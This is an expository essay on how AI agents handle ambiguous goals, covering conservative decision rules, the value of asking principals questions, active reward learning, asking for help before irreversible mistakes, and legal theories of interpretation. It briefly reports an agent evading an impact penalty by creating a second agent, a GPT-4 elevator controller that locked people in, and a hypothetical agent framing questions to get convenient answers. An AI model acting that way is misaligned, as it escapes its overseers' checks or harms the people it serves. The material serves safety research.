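The agent should leave the tanks open. If it will never learn anything more, the open tanks are worth 7.6 and it should seal them. The two options are equally good when the chance of learning is one half. Bensinger's other agent, which has fixed weights on light and heavy water, expects to learn nothing more about its goal and would seal the tanks. An agent may also give up some value to learn sooner, for example by asking.

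Irreversible mistakes also limit what anyone can prove about learning agents. As Cohen and Hutter point out, an unrestricted environment can contain traps, states from which an agent cannot recover. An agent that has to try things to learn about them may fall into a trap on its first attempt, so no method can guarantee a limit on its total regret in every such environment.

The agent's list of candidates may also be incomplete, so an act that looks fine under all of them could rule out a refinement that nobody has thought of yet. One response, attainable utility preservation, penalizes acts that greatly change the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals, including ones no one has assigned to it. An agent that used up the plant's entire supply of pure water would incur this penalty whichever water its principal meant. Armstrong has constructed a case in which an agent avoids the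 penalty by creating a second agent, so the formula does not fully capture the idea of leaving options open.

A cautious agent can also avoid creating new questions about what its goal means. Armstrong's *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* advises avoiding worlds so unlike the present that closely related terms come to mean different things. One such world contains an engineered species that wants to be enslaved but does not enjoy it. Existing ideas about freedom and welfare give conflicting answers about how to treat such beings, but nobody has to resolve the conflict if the species is never created.

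### Too much caution, or the wrong kind

Critics say that a cautious agent will end up doing nothing. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which planning for the worst case did more harm than good. In a comment on the forum post about their paper, Rohin Shah wrote that it is unclear whether any method that ignores what people value can be safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and still useful enough to replace other AI techniques. A discussion of *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* raises the case where every option is unpalatable but doing nothing is clearly worse, so an agent that freezes because all its options seem bad is making a mistake.

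The water table shows that the answer depends on how bad inaction is. Without a mixture, the worst-case agent made nothing because an empty tank was worth 0. If the plants will die without water, an empty tank might be worth −8 under both candidates, and the same agent would make all light water, whose worst case is −2. The original problem was the assumption that inaction is harmless, not a bias in the rule. That mistake is easy to make when 0 looks like the natural value for doing nothing.

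Every conservative method compares the agent's acts with a baseline that people have to choose. Quantilizers use the base distribution, pessimistic agents use precedent and the mentor, and the Lavaland robot used average conditions in training. Taylor et al. discuss a proposal to measure an AI's impact against what would have happened if it had done nothing. By this measure, an AI that builds a house for someone would have a smaller impact if it then kept the person from moving in, since living there would change the person's life and the local economy. Taylor et al. suggest exempting effects that follow from achieving the goal, but this could also exempt effects people don't intend, such as the house later collapsing because of its design.

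These methods also require a choice of how cautious the agent should be, and their mathematics gives no basis for choosing a particular q, β or α. Armstrong objects that q and β do not encode any useful guideline for how conservative an agent should be in a given situation, and proposes that caution should rise with splintering. An agent should act normally while all the natural refinements of its goal agree, become conservative when they differ, and become very conservative when they differ a lot. This also answers much of the objection that caution would paralyse the agent, because the water agent could fill tanks from the tap as normal and slow down only when it came to the valve for heavy water.

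Another approach is to adjust the degree of caution from experience. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) raises it after each observed violation and lowers it slightly after each safe action, so that the long-run rate of violations stays at or below a chosen target. This target is easier to understand than the parameter it replaces. But the method raises caution only after a violation has occurred, so it suits small, frequent errors better than a single irreversible one.

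Armstrong's proposal suits a coarse goal better, because it ties caution to how much the candidate refinements disagree. It still leaves some arbitrary choice, since someone has to decide how large a disagreement matters. The largest regret of the best available act is a more useful measure of disagreement than a count of conflicting refinements, because ten readings of an instruction may differ only over the color of the tanks. In the water case the largest regret is 4 with a mixture and 6 without one, and it would be close to 0 for the color of the tanks. An agent could act at once when the figure is low and hold back when it is high, provided it has found a defensible common scale for its candidates.

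## Asking people what they meant

An agent that holds back because its candidate refinements conflict can ask the principal which one is right. But asking interrupts the principal and delays the work, so the agent has to weigh these drawbacks against what it expects to gain from the answer.

### What an answer is worth

In the water case, suppose the agent can ask whether the principal wants light or heavy water, and the answer is certain to be correct. The principal will say "light" with a probability of 0.8, and the agent will then make all light water, which is worth 10. Otherwise the principal will say "heavy", and the agent will make all heavy water, which is worth 4. The expected value of asking first is

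0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8

Without the answer, the agent's best option is all light water, with an expected value of 7.6. The answer is therefore worth 1.2, and the agent should ask as long as asking reduces the expected value by less than that. Decision theorists call this figure the *expected value of perfect information*. It equals the average regret of acting without the answer, since choosing all light water has a regret of 6 in the 20% of cases where heavy water was right.

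People can give wrong answers because they misread the question or reply in a hurry. Suppose the answer is right 90% of the time, whichever water the principal wants.

| Answer | Probability of this answer | Probability that light is right, given the answer | Best act | Its expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Light" | 0.74 | 0.97 | All light water | 9.68 |
| "Heavy" | 0.26 | 0.31 | Mixture | 3.92 |

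The average over the two rows is 8.18, so this answer is worth 0.58, about half as much as a perfect one. After "heavy", the agent should make the mixture rather than all heavy water, because there is still a 31% chance that "light" was the right answer. It should make all heavy water only if answers are right more than about 98% of the time. If they are right less than about 76% of the time, it should make all light water whatever the principal says, and the answer is worth nothing. An agent that asks about every detail may wear out the principal's patience and make the answers this unreliable.

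The value of an answer also depends on what the agent can do with it. If the plant cannot make a mixture, the answer that is right 90% of the time is worthless, because using only light water is still the best choice even if the answer is "heavy". If the agent can replace the water later for a loss of 1, it can fill the tanks with light water first and ask afterwards. With a perfect answer, this has an expected value of 8.6, only 0.2 less than asking first, so the agent does not need to stop work while it waits for a reply, but it should ask before doing anything it cannot undo.

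These figures depend on how the two columns are scaled relative to each other. Multiplying the heavy column by ten raises the value of a perfect answer from 1.2 to 5.2. If an agent doesn't know how much is at stake under each reading, it can't tell how much effort asking is worth.

### Choosing an informative question

Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that a choice between two options provides at most one bit of information. An agent therefore needs at least 20 such answers to single out one of a million candidate rewards, compared with one for the two candidates in CoinRun.

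Inverse reward design, the method from Lavaland, learns from a single reward that the designer has written. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) show that this reward can leave out preferences the designer forgot. In their example, Alice is setting up a program to buy flights. She likes cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward counts only the price, so the program picks a $6 flight with a layover when she would prefer a $7 nonstop. She adds a penalty for layovers, and the program picks the $7 flight. She thinks she has finished, but she has forgotten about overnight flights, and the program later buys one.

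In the active version of the method, Alice chooses between two rewards, one that would pick the $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the $7 nonstop to both, so her original reward could not show how she ranks these two. When she chooses the reward that picks the $8 flight, the program learns that she will pay more to fly by day.

To select a question, the program estimates how much the answer would tell it about the true reward:

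information = H(answer) − average over candidate rewards of H(answer if that candidate is true)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about what Alice will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew her true reward, because she sometimes answers inconsistently. In the water case, a perfect answer provides 0.72 − 0 = 0.72 bits, and an answer that is right 90% of the time provides 0.83 − 0.47 = 0.36 bits. Without the second term, the agent would prefer to ask the less reliable person.

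Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated people on a set of 100 flights described by 20 features and on a grid with 20 hot and cold objects. Inverse reward design did better than small sets of options on the first question, because a designer who can choose from every possible reward reveals a lot at once. But the small sets did better after as few as five questions, even when the program selected them at random, and selecting them for information helped considerably more. Large differences between the options can make them hard to compare, so the researchers also tried *feature queries*, where Alice adjusts the weights of one or a few features while the program holds the rest fixed. These worked well even with one adjustable feature per question.

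The method can become confident and wrong if none of its candidates is right. In one experiment, the true reward depended on combinations of features, but one version of the program considered only simple weighted sums. Its uncertainty fell as the answers came in, while its regret in new environments stayed high. Like the original method, the method cannot learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, so someone has to include heavy water in the situations the water agent can ask about.

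Estimating how much information an answer would provide takes a lot of computation for large neural networks, because the program needs many plausible reward models to compare. Zhou and Biyik reduced this computation by tracking uncertainty along a small number of directions in the network's parameters. On standard control tasks, their method needed no more answers than four other methods and ran much faster.

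### Asking only what could change the plan

A question can provide a lot of information and still be of little use. If the principal is equally likely to want blue tanks or green tanks, asking about the color provides one bit of information, compared with 0.72 bits from asking about the water. But the color question may be worth almost nothing, while the water question is worth 1.2.

An agent can instead choose questions that reduce its largest possible regret. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) tested this on 20 small random problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions. A program found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, less than one for each unknown reward. It had almost eliminated regret while it was still very uncertain about the rewards. The program needed further questions to prove that the policy was nearly optimal.

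Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, apply the idea to an instruction that leaves out side effects. A robot has to turn off a switch. It knows it may change some things, such as its own position, and must not change others. The user has said nothing about the rest, which include a clean carpet, three boxes and some doors. The robot assumes it must not change any of these until the user gives permission.

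Asking about every feature would be tedious, so the robot first finds the relevant ones:

1. It plans as if the user would permit everything. The fastest route crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. It forbids itself the carpet and plans again. The new best route moves a box and opens a door, so these are relevant too.
3. It repeats this with other combinations of the relevant features forbidden, until no new feature appears.

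In the example, the relevant features are the carpet, two boxes and one door. The robot never needs to ask about the third box, because it would leave that box alone whatever the user permitted.

If the robot can ask only once, about at most k features, it has to choose among the relevant ones. For each possible question Q, it considers an adversary who picks a good route π′ that changes at most k of the unmentioned features, and supposes that the user would permit exactly those changes. The largest regret of the question is

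MR(Q) = max over π′ of [value of π′ − value of the robot's best permitted route after asking Q]

and the robot asks the question with the smallest MR. Some invented times show how this works for k = 2. Suppose the carpet route takes 5 minutes. Opening the door allows three more routes, which take 8 minutes if the robot moves the first box, 9 if it moves the second, and 12 if it walks around both. A long detour that changes nothing takes 20.

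| The robot asks about | Worst case | Robot's time | Best possible time | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | User would permit first box and door | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Carpet and first box | User would permit first box and door | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| First box and door | User would permit only the carpet | 20 | 5 | 15 |

The largest regret for each of the three remaining pairs is 12 or 15, so the robot should ask about the carpet and the door. The door is a good choice because three routes depend on it.

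The number of possible questions grows quickly, so the algorithm avoids checking them all. It starts with one question, finds the adversary's most damaging reply, and adds the features in that reply to a working list. It then tries other questions made from the list, skipping any that would leave a reply it has already found at least as damaging as before. It stops when the replies involve no new features, and Zhang and colleagues proved that the best question found by then is the best overall. They ran 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid with 10 randomly placed carpets. The algorithm always matched an exhaustive search and took less time. A simpler greedy method did nearly as well when the robot could ask about very few features or almost all of them. The greedy method was furthest behind when the robot could ask about 4 of 10 relevant carpets.

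A poor question makes this robot slower but not more dangerous, because every unmentioned feature stays locked until the user unlocks it. Alice's program lacks this protection because it plans with the average of the rewards it considers possible. But the robot depends on correct answers and a complete list of features. For example, a water agent whose list contains only the water level would never ask about isotopes.

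The robot in this example could always take the long detour. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up by the same researchers, covers robots that start without a route they know is safe. The aim is to ask as few questions as possible, on average, before finding a safe route or proving that none exists.

### Asking about what the teaching missed

An agent can also use its record of past teaching to work out where it needs help. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person demonstrates how a robot arm should carry a mug of coffee. The person carefully keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to people. A robot that assumes every demonstration shows exactly what the person wants may conclude that closeness to people is fine. It then has to use its first questions to correct that mistake.

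The method sorts the task's features into three groups. It keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the features the person handled consistently. For the features the person neglected, it discards what it learned and assumes nothing about their weights. It uses a language model to estimate which features are irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple, and assumes their weights are near zero. The robot then shows the person two movements and asks which is better, choosing the pair for which it expects the answer to be most informative. Since most of its remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, the pairs tend to differ in those. The robot can also explain what it is unsure about and ask the person to concentrate on that.

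In simulations of this task and a similar one near a stove, the robot started with 10 demonstrations. Merker and colleagues measured the quality of the movements it rated highest. The corrected starting beliefs improved that quality over the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one version of the stove task.

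Twelve people then tried four versions of the coffee task, with and without the corrected beliefs and with and without explanations, answering 10 questions for each of two neglected features. Both changes significantly improved what the robot learned, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations made the questions easier to answer but did not significantly improve people's sense that they could express what the robot needed to learn. Participants had no significant preference for any of the four versions.

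The study gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so it did not test whether the robot could find them itself. Mistakes in identifying these features were harmful in the simulations, because a robot that wrongly flagged a feature threw away good information about it. Merker and colleagues also told the participants the task's objectives. The results are therefore good evidence about questions whose answers people already know, but weaker evidence about questions that have never occurred to them.

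Directing someone's attention to one feature can also hide the trade-off between that feature and the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the highlighted feature. In simulations with a single neglected feature, the robots that gave explanations improved quickly and then got worse, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the rest. The water agent would learn more by asking whether the principal would accept half as much water to get the right kind than by asking, "Do you care which isotope is in the tank?"

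### Guarantees when mistakes are permanent

The methods so far choose among questions about a reward. An agent can also ask a mentor what to do in a particular situation, which is useful if it might otherwise make a mistake it can't undo. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how rarely such an agent can ask. At step t, let μₜ be the probability that its action avoids catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, given that none has happened yet. Its chance of getting through all T steps is the product

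μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Small risks add up. If every step carries a risk of one in a thousand, the chance of surviving 10,000 steps is about 0.005%.

The first result is that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, then on some problems the agent's probability of causing a catastrophe approaches 1 as T grows, even though the mentor would never cause one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions and makes the right action in each independent of the right action in the others. An agent that seldom asks learns nothing about most regions and has to guess in them.

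The positive result needs three main assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy from a class that the agent knows and could learn if mistakes were harmless.
- What the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations. If x and x′ are two situations and π is the mentor's policy, then |μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′) for some constant L.
- The agent can measure how far a new situation is from those it has asked about.

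The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's actions from occasional questions. Before it takes a predicted action, it finds the most similar situation where the mentor chose that action, and asks for help if the distance is too great. The learning keeps the number of mistakes low, and the distance check keeps each mistake small. If situations have n dimensions and stay within a bounded range, the agent's extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor's is at most a constant times

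T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

which approaches 0 as T grows. The share of steps on which the agent asks also approaches 0.

An agent must do its task as well as avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to total reward. It measures regret, the agent's shortfall in reward relative to the mentor, over separate runs from the same starting point. An agent that enters a trap at the first step therefore keeps falling further behind a mentor who avoided it. Some earlier definitions of regret compared the two only in the states the agent reached, so an agent counted as successful if it did as well as possible inside the trap. Under the stricter definition, both regret and the number of questions grow no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from constant and logarithmic factors.

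The limit on questions grows almost as fast as T when n is large. Ignoring constants, the limit over a million steps is about 3% of the steps for n = 1 and 53% for n = 10. The agent also needs a perfect measure of distance, which nobody knows how to build. The result shows that an agent can in principle become safe and self-sufficient, but Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

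The distance assumption is especially hard to satisfy when an agent's goal is coarse. If the agent described tanks of water by appearance, a tank of light water and a tank of heavy water would be close together but affect plants differently, so the assumption would fail unless L were very large. The researchers reply, citing the example of spots on X-rays, that a good description would place two cases far apart if their risks differed sharply. This is correct, but an agent with such a description has already learned the distinction that its goal left out.

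A mentor may also be unavailable. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) considers an agent that can abstain instead of asking, and that learns only where it can be sure an error would not be catastrophic.

### Asking too late

Experiments in CoinRun show how hard it can be for an agent to recognize when it needs help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent trained on levels with the coin at the far right. Its mentor was a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. On 1,000 new levels with moved coins, the first agent could ask the mentor which action to take next.

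In the first experiments, the agent asked when it was unsure which action to take, using five measures of uncertainty. All five improved its results. But the agent rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level. It mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall.

They then tried an anomaly detector, a program that flags observations unlike those in training. It did better than the uncertainty measures, especially when it used the agent's internal features rather than the raw image. But asking at random moments worked about as well as the detector and significantly better than the uncertainty measures, probably because the agent got help earlier in the level.

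To see how much the timing could improve, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs directly on the moved-coin levels to decide when to ask. The one given the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and tended to ask near ledges. The researchers infer that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin at all.

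This result comes from one game and one training method, and the mentor supplied actions without explaining the goal. Still, it fits the general problem with proxy goals, because an agent that has learned only "go right" has no reason to be unsure when it passes a coin.

### Objections to relying on questions

Critics doubt that an advanced agent could always explain the distinction it has found. An image classifier can show two pictures and ask which shows a collapsed lung, but an agent may find that its goal depends on a difference between two abstract concepts that people have no words for. The usual reply is that the agent can show the consequences instead. Mindermann and colleagues designed their questions so that Alice could answer by looking at the behavior each reward would produce, and the water agent could show its principal two greenhouses a month after watering. This works only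 when the candidates lead to differences that people can see. It would fail if two refinements of "happy" differed only in some pattern of brain activity, because both sets of pictures would show people smiling.

An intelligent agent might find a better way to put the question, but then the question is no longer an independent safeguard, because it relies on the agent wanting to know what the principal meant. That motivation may be what went wrong in training. For example, an agent that has learned to value anything watery may ask sensible questions about flow rates and never mention isotopes. It might also word its questions to get a convenient answer.

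Designers can protect parts of the process from the agent's judgment. Zhang and colleagues' robot leaves unmentioned features locked however badly it chooses its questions. Random requests for help, like those in CoinRun, don't depend on the agent noticing anything, and they give the mentor a chance to see what the agent has missed. These measures make the agent's framing less important, but it still matters because a feature can be locked only if it is on the list, and random checks are unlikely to catch a rare mistake before it happens.

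The agent also needs to know whom to ask, and the concept "programmer" can splinter like any other. If the diamond maximizer's concept of a programmer requires carbon atoms to be fundamental, it will find no programmers in a quantum universe. The problem could also arise in more ordinary cases, such as when a plant manager has retired or a software assistant answers the manager's messages. Asking who counts as the principal doesn't solve this, because the agent must already have decided whose answer to accept.

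The agent could use a conservative concept of its principal, accepting an answer only from someone who counts as the principal under every serious candidate refinement and keeping to its cautious default if no one does. It could also ask important questions early, while the manager who gave the instruction is still at the plant. Both measures mean the agent can get fewer answers, and the second works only for questions it can foresee.

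The last objection is that people may have no settled answer, as may have been true of many respondents in the 1950 survey about communist journalists. Most of the methods above would miss this, because they require a choice between options and assume that the choice reflects a true reward. For example, Merker and colleagues' model treats an even split between two movements as evidence that the two are about equally good, but the person may have been unable to compare them.

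An agent can check for this by allowing "no preference" as an answer and repeating important questions in a different order. If the principal has no preference, the agent can follow up with the small improvement test. If the test shows that the options are incommensurable, there is no correct answer to learn, so the value of 1.2 for an answer no longer applies.

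## Deciding when nobody has settled the meaning

How words get their meaning partly determines how often a question about a goal has no correct answer. The word "water" may have already applied to heavy water, or failed to apply to it, before anyone knew about isotopes. If meanings can be settled this way, an agent could discover whether an instruction covers a case its principal never considered; otherwise, someone has to choose.

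### Did "water" already cover heavy water?

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, argued that a word can have a definite application that nobody yet knows. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, exactly like Earth except that its rivers and lakes contain a different compound, XYZ, in place of H₂O. The two liquids are indistinguishable at normal temperatures and pressures. In 1750, before chemists could analyze either liquid, an English speaker on Earth and their double on Twin Earth would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Putnam argued that the word nevertheless applied to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

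On this account, people explain "water" by pointing to samples, and the word applies to any liquid that is the same as most of what they call "water". Scientists have to find out what makes two samples the same liquid, which may take a long time. Someone on Earth in 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water" would have made a mistake that nobody at the time could correct. Putnam added that speakers rely on experts. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still applied only to elms because other people could tell the difference.

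An agent that accepted this account would do research to decide whether heavy water (deuterium oxide) counts as water. It would find out what was in the tanks its principal had pointed to, then ask chemists whether heavy water is the same liquid.

LaPorte (2003), in *Chemical Kind Term Reference and the Discovery of Essence*, denies that scientists generally discover the answers to such questions. In his thought experiment, as described in Hendry (2006), *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds*, scientists who trained before the discovery of isotopes travel to a planet where heavy water fills the rivers and lakes. Fish from Earth soon die in it, so the travelers conclude that it is not water. Meanwhile, chemists at home discover isotopes and decide that heavy water is water. LaPorte thinks neither group is mistaken, because earlier usage left open whether heavy water counts as water,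 and each group then settled the question.

Hendry replies that the question already had an answer. Lavoisier, who helped introduce the name "hydrogen" in the 1780s, used the names of elements for components that survive chemical reactions and explain how their compounds behave. That behaviour depends mostly on the electric charge of the nucleus, which is the same in protium and deuterium. The mass of the nucleus usually matters very little. For example, reactions with the heavier of chlorine's two common isotopes are slower by a factor of only about 1.01. Hydrogen is an extreme case, since heavy water slows various metabolic processes by a factor of 6 or 7. Hendry concludes that "hydrogen" always included deuterium, and that heavy water is therefore water as long as the same interests govern the names of compounds.

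Massimi (2012), in *Dwatery ocean*, also objects to LaPorte's argument. Suppose people had called deuterium oxide "dwater" and classed it as something other than water. Massimi argues that they could not use this term to make reliable predictions about new samples unless they defined it by chemical composition, which would bring back Putnam's assumptions.

But other classifications had supporters. In the 1930s the chemist Ida Noddack argued that protium and deuterium were not chemically identical, because electrolysis can separate them, and she proposed a system of about 260 isotope-elements. Massimi notes that the philosopher Paul Needham's proposal to classify substances by their thermodynamic behavior would also make heavy water a separate substance.

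Hendry's account of how chemists use the word "water" seems persuasive, but it depends on chemists' interests. A gardener who asks for water does not care what survives a chemical reaction, and has an interest closer to that of the fish. So even if heavy water has always been water, this establishes only what the instruction literally covered, and chemists' authority on the word gives them no special authority over the gardener's goal.

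### Words that referred to two things

Some words may never have had a single definite application. Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) considers "mass" as physicists used it before relativity. Its possible successors in relativity are *proper mass*, which is the same for every observer, and *relativistic mass*, which increases with speed. Newtonian physicists believed that mass was the same for every observer and that momentum was mass times velocity. Proper mass fits only the first belief, and relativistic mass only the second. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field held that there is no fact about which quantity the old word referred to, and that it "partially referred" to both.

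The difference rarely matters at everyday speeds. For an airliner, the two masses differ by less than one part in a trillion. At 60% of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is 25% greater.

Thomas Kuhn saw a more radical break between Newton's and Einstein's theories. As *Meaning spaces* recounts, he denied that physicists can derive Newton's laws from Einstein's by considering only low speeds, because the laws they derive resemble Newton's but are not the same. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) accepts that definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise, but argues that this does not normally make their reference indeterminate.

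Suppose an agent must keep a cargo's mass below a limit that someone set before relativity. If Field is right, the agent can rely on any conclusion that holds for both kinds of mass, as it would under a conservative rule. But if the two kinds give different answers, the question is unsettled, so probabilities do not help. The agent then needs a reason to choose one kind, and the word's history does not provide it. If Kuhn is right, even apparent agreement at low speeds does not prove that the old concept has survived. If Papineau is right, the agent will seldom face this problem with scientific terms, and should look for an ordinary answer before deciding that none exists.

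### Borderline cases that carry value

The choice matters more when a category determines what an agent will produce or protect. The diamond maximizer faces a small example of this once it knows that atoms have nuclei. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as carbon-12, the most common isotope, but it has two more neutrons and is radioactive. The agent could know everything about carbon-14 and still not know whether a diamond made of it counts. Half of the carbon-14 would turn into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, which would matter to a principal who wanted the diamonds to last, but the agent's goal does not include any reason for wanting diamonds.

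The category "person" raises the same problem with more at stake. Typical people can plan, feel empathy and use language in which phrases contain other phrases. Chimpanzees have the first two abilities but not the third, and their frontal cortex is smaller. Even if scientists knew everything about chimpanzees' brains, someone would still have to decide which abilities matter for a goal such as "protect persons". A programmer who redefined "person" as a list of brain structures and abilities would be making that decision, perhaps without noticing.

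Armstrong uses honor to show how the qualities grouped in one category can stop going together over time. Honor has included personal integrity, reputation, high rank, chastity and a readiness to take revenge, yet people in societies that prized it felt that it was one thing. Armstrong asks what would have happened if Homer had programmed an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honor. In a society where these qualities no longer go together, the AI would have to choose among them, perhaps between a person's reputation and their integrity.

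A concept can also split without any scientific discovery. Another of Armstrong's examples is a Croat in the 1980s who was a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. This was a single clear identity until events in the 1990s brought its parts into conflict.

Future technology could create harder cases, such as the engineered species that wants to be enslaved but does not enjoy it. Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution* describes a less extreme one. An AI is supposed to maximize the stock value of the company it runs. It develops semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, to serve as companions and personal assistants, and gives prototypes to the shareholders. As the AI planned from the start, the government then bans further production and the company shuts down. This leaves the shareholders with worthless shares but also with the only bears in existence,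 which bring them status and are excellent at managing their social media accounts.

Whether the shareholders are better off depends on whether the bears are worth more than the lost share price. It is harder to say whether anyone should have created the bears. Armstrong would want to know whether they can suffer and what they want. The judgment would be easy if, for example, they were in constant pain. But if they feel a little and are content to serve, people might compare them to pets or to servants, and their verdict could depend on which comparison they thought of first. Further measurements of the bears would not show which comparison was right.

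The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart identified two handicaps in making rules for the future. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) quotes his names for them, "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim". Learning more facts reduces the ignorance but can make the indeterminacy more obvious, because each new distinction raises the question of whether it matters. For example, the discovery of deuterium raised the question of whether heavy water would satisfy the instruction "fill the tanks with water".

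Even when a goal has no single right refinement, some refinements are unacceptable. Armstrong observes that people's judgments in strange cases may depend on accidents but are usually not stupid. For example, people rarely conclude that hacking the stock ticker is the moral way to raise a company's share price. Similarly, a statue of a happy person would not satisfy any sensible refinement of "make people happy".

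### How lawyers handle unclear rules

Courts often have to apply rules to cases that lawmakers never considered. Hart's standard example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. It clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. According to Hart, a judge in an unclear case makes "a fresh choice between open alternatives". He thought some discretion was inevitable and useful, because lawmakers cannot foresee every situation.

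Hart attributed this problem to the *open texture* of language, a term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness in that it arises because no definition can anticipate every new case. "Heap" is vague because some familiar piles of sand may or may not be heaps. "Gold" seems precise, but people would not know what to call a metal that passed every test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation. "Water" could likewise seem clear until somebody produced a tank of deuterium oxide.

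A judge or an agent can settle an unclear case in several ways.

**The agent can follow ordinary usage.** If a rule bans vehicles from a park, this approach keeps out an ambulance but allows a horse, because people don't ordinarily call a horse a vehicle. It makes decisions predictable and leaves little room for the agent's own values. But it doesn't settle cases so new that no usage exists, and it can defeat the rule's purpose.

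**An agent can follow the rule's purpose.** If the rule is there to keep visitors safe, the ambulance may enter and the horse may not. A purpose can also show which features of an example matter. Hart describes a father who shows his son what to do by taking off his hat before entering a church. The son can't tell from the act alone which parts of it to copy. Ronald Dworkin, a critic of Hart, holds that such a practice gets its meaning from the value it serves, which here is courtesy.

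A rule's purposes can also conflict. If the park rule is for both safety and quiet, a fast, silent electric scooter preserves the quiet but threatens safety. A broad reading of a purpose can also give an agent too much power. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, now an old model, control an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. After learning of a lockdown during a virus outbreak, GPT-4 locked a couple in the elevator for their safety. It later released them because keeping them there might do more harm than good.

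An agent could choose the most coherent reading, as Dworkin's ideal judge does. The judge lists possible readings, discards those that do not fit most of the important past decisions, and chooses the one that presents the law in its best moral light. The test of fit works like the test for a candidate refinement. For example, if the park has bicycle racks beside the pond, a reading that bans bicycles fits poorly. But as Caputo explains, which reading the judge finds morally best depends partly on the judge's own sense of justice. An agent that copied this method would fill gaps in its principal's values with its own.

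Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, thinks judges should reason from similar cases and avoid general theories where they can. People can then agree on a result without agreeing on the deeper reasons for it. This could help an agent with several principals. Two owners of a greenhouse might both choose light watering, one because it suits the plants and the other because it costs less. But as Sunstein acknowledges, any two things are alike in countless ways, so the judge needs a standard for which similarities matter.

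Researchers at the University of Washington have tried to find such standards by consulting experts. In one case Caputo describes, about legal strategy for a mobile game company, experts compared possible AI responses and explained what would have changed their preferences, such as learning that many of the users were minors. An agent could ask its principal similar questions, such as "What would make you change your mind about heavy water?", and would learn more from the answer than from a single yes or no.

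**The agent can leave the choice to the principal**, much as a legal system leaves it to the legislature to amend an unclear law. The principal keeps control, but has to spend time on the question and may not be available. How the agent asks the question can also influence the choice, as it did in the survey about communist journalists. The agent should therefore explain that it is asking for a decision and describe the consequences of each option fairly.

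These approaches work better together than separately. If the agent knows why the principal gave an instruction, it should normally start with that purpose, since people usually want water or diamonds for a reason. It can then rule out readings that conflict with the principal's other goals. Ordinary usage is a good default for minor choices because the principal will expect it. If the remaining readings differ greatly in value, the principal should choose. In the teddy bear case, the first three steps might narrow the options, but they would not show whether contented, barely sentient servants are acceptable.

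### Interpretive rules for AI

He et al. tested whether methods from law could make AI systems interpret rules more consistently. They adapted 56 rules from the document that guides Anthropic's Claude, and asked five open models to judge whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. This happened in more than 85% of conversations for two rules, one of which required the response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

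The researchers then told the models how to interpret the rules, using 12 strategies adapted from legal practice. A "narrow" strategy kept close to the text and a "broad" one considered its purpose. Without instructions, the models usually leaned toward the broad reading, although this varied by rule. The researchers tested the strategies on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. For each rule, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models were given no strategy. Many strategies helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

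In another experiment, the researchers rewrote rules to make them less ambiguous. One model judged each conversation 12 times, following a different strategy each time. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 if all 12 judgments match, 0.41 if one differs from the other 11, and 1 if they split evenly. These are the averages over the 5,000 conversations:

| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Revised wording |
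|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and reputation | 0.345 | 0.096 |
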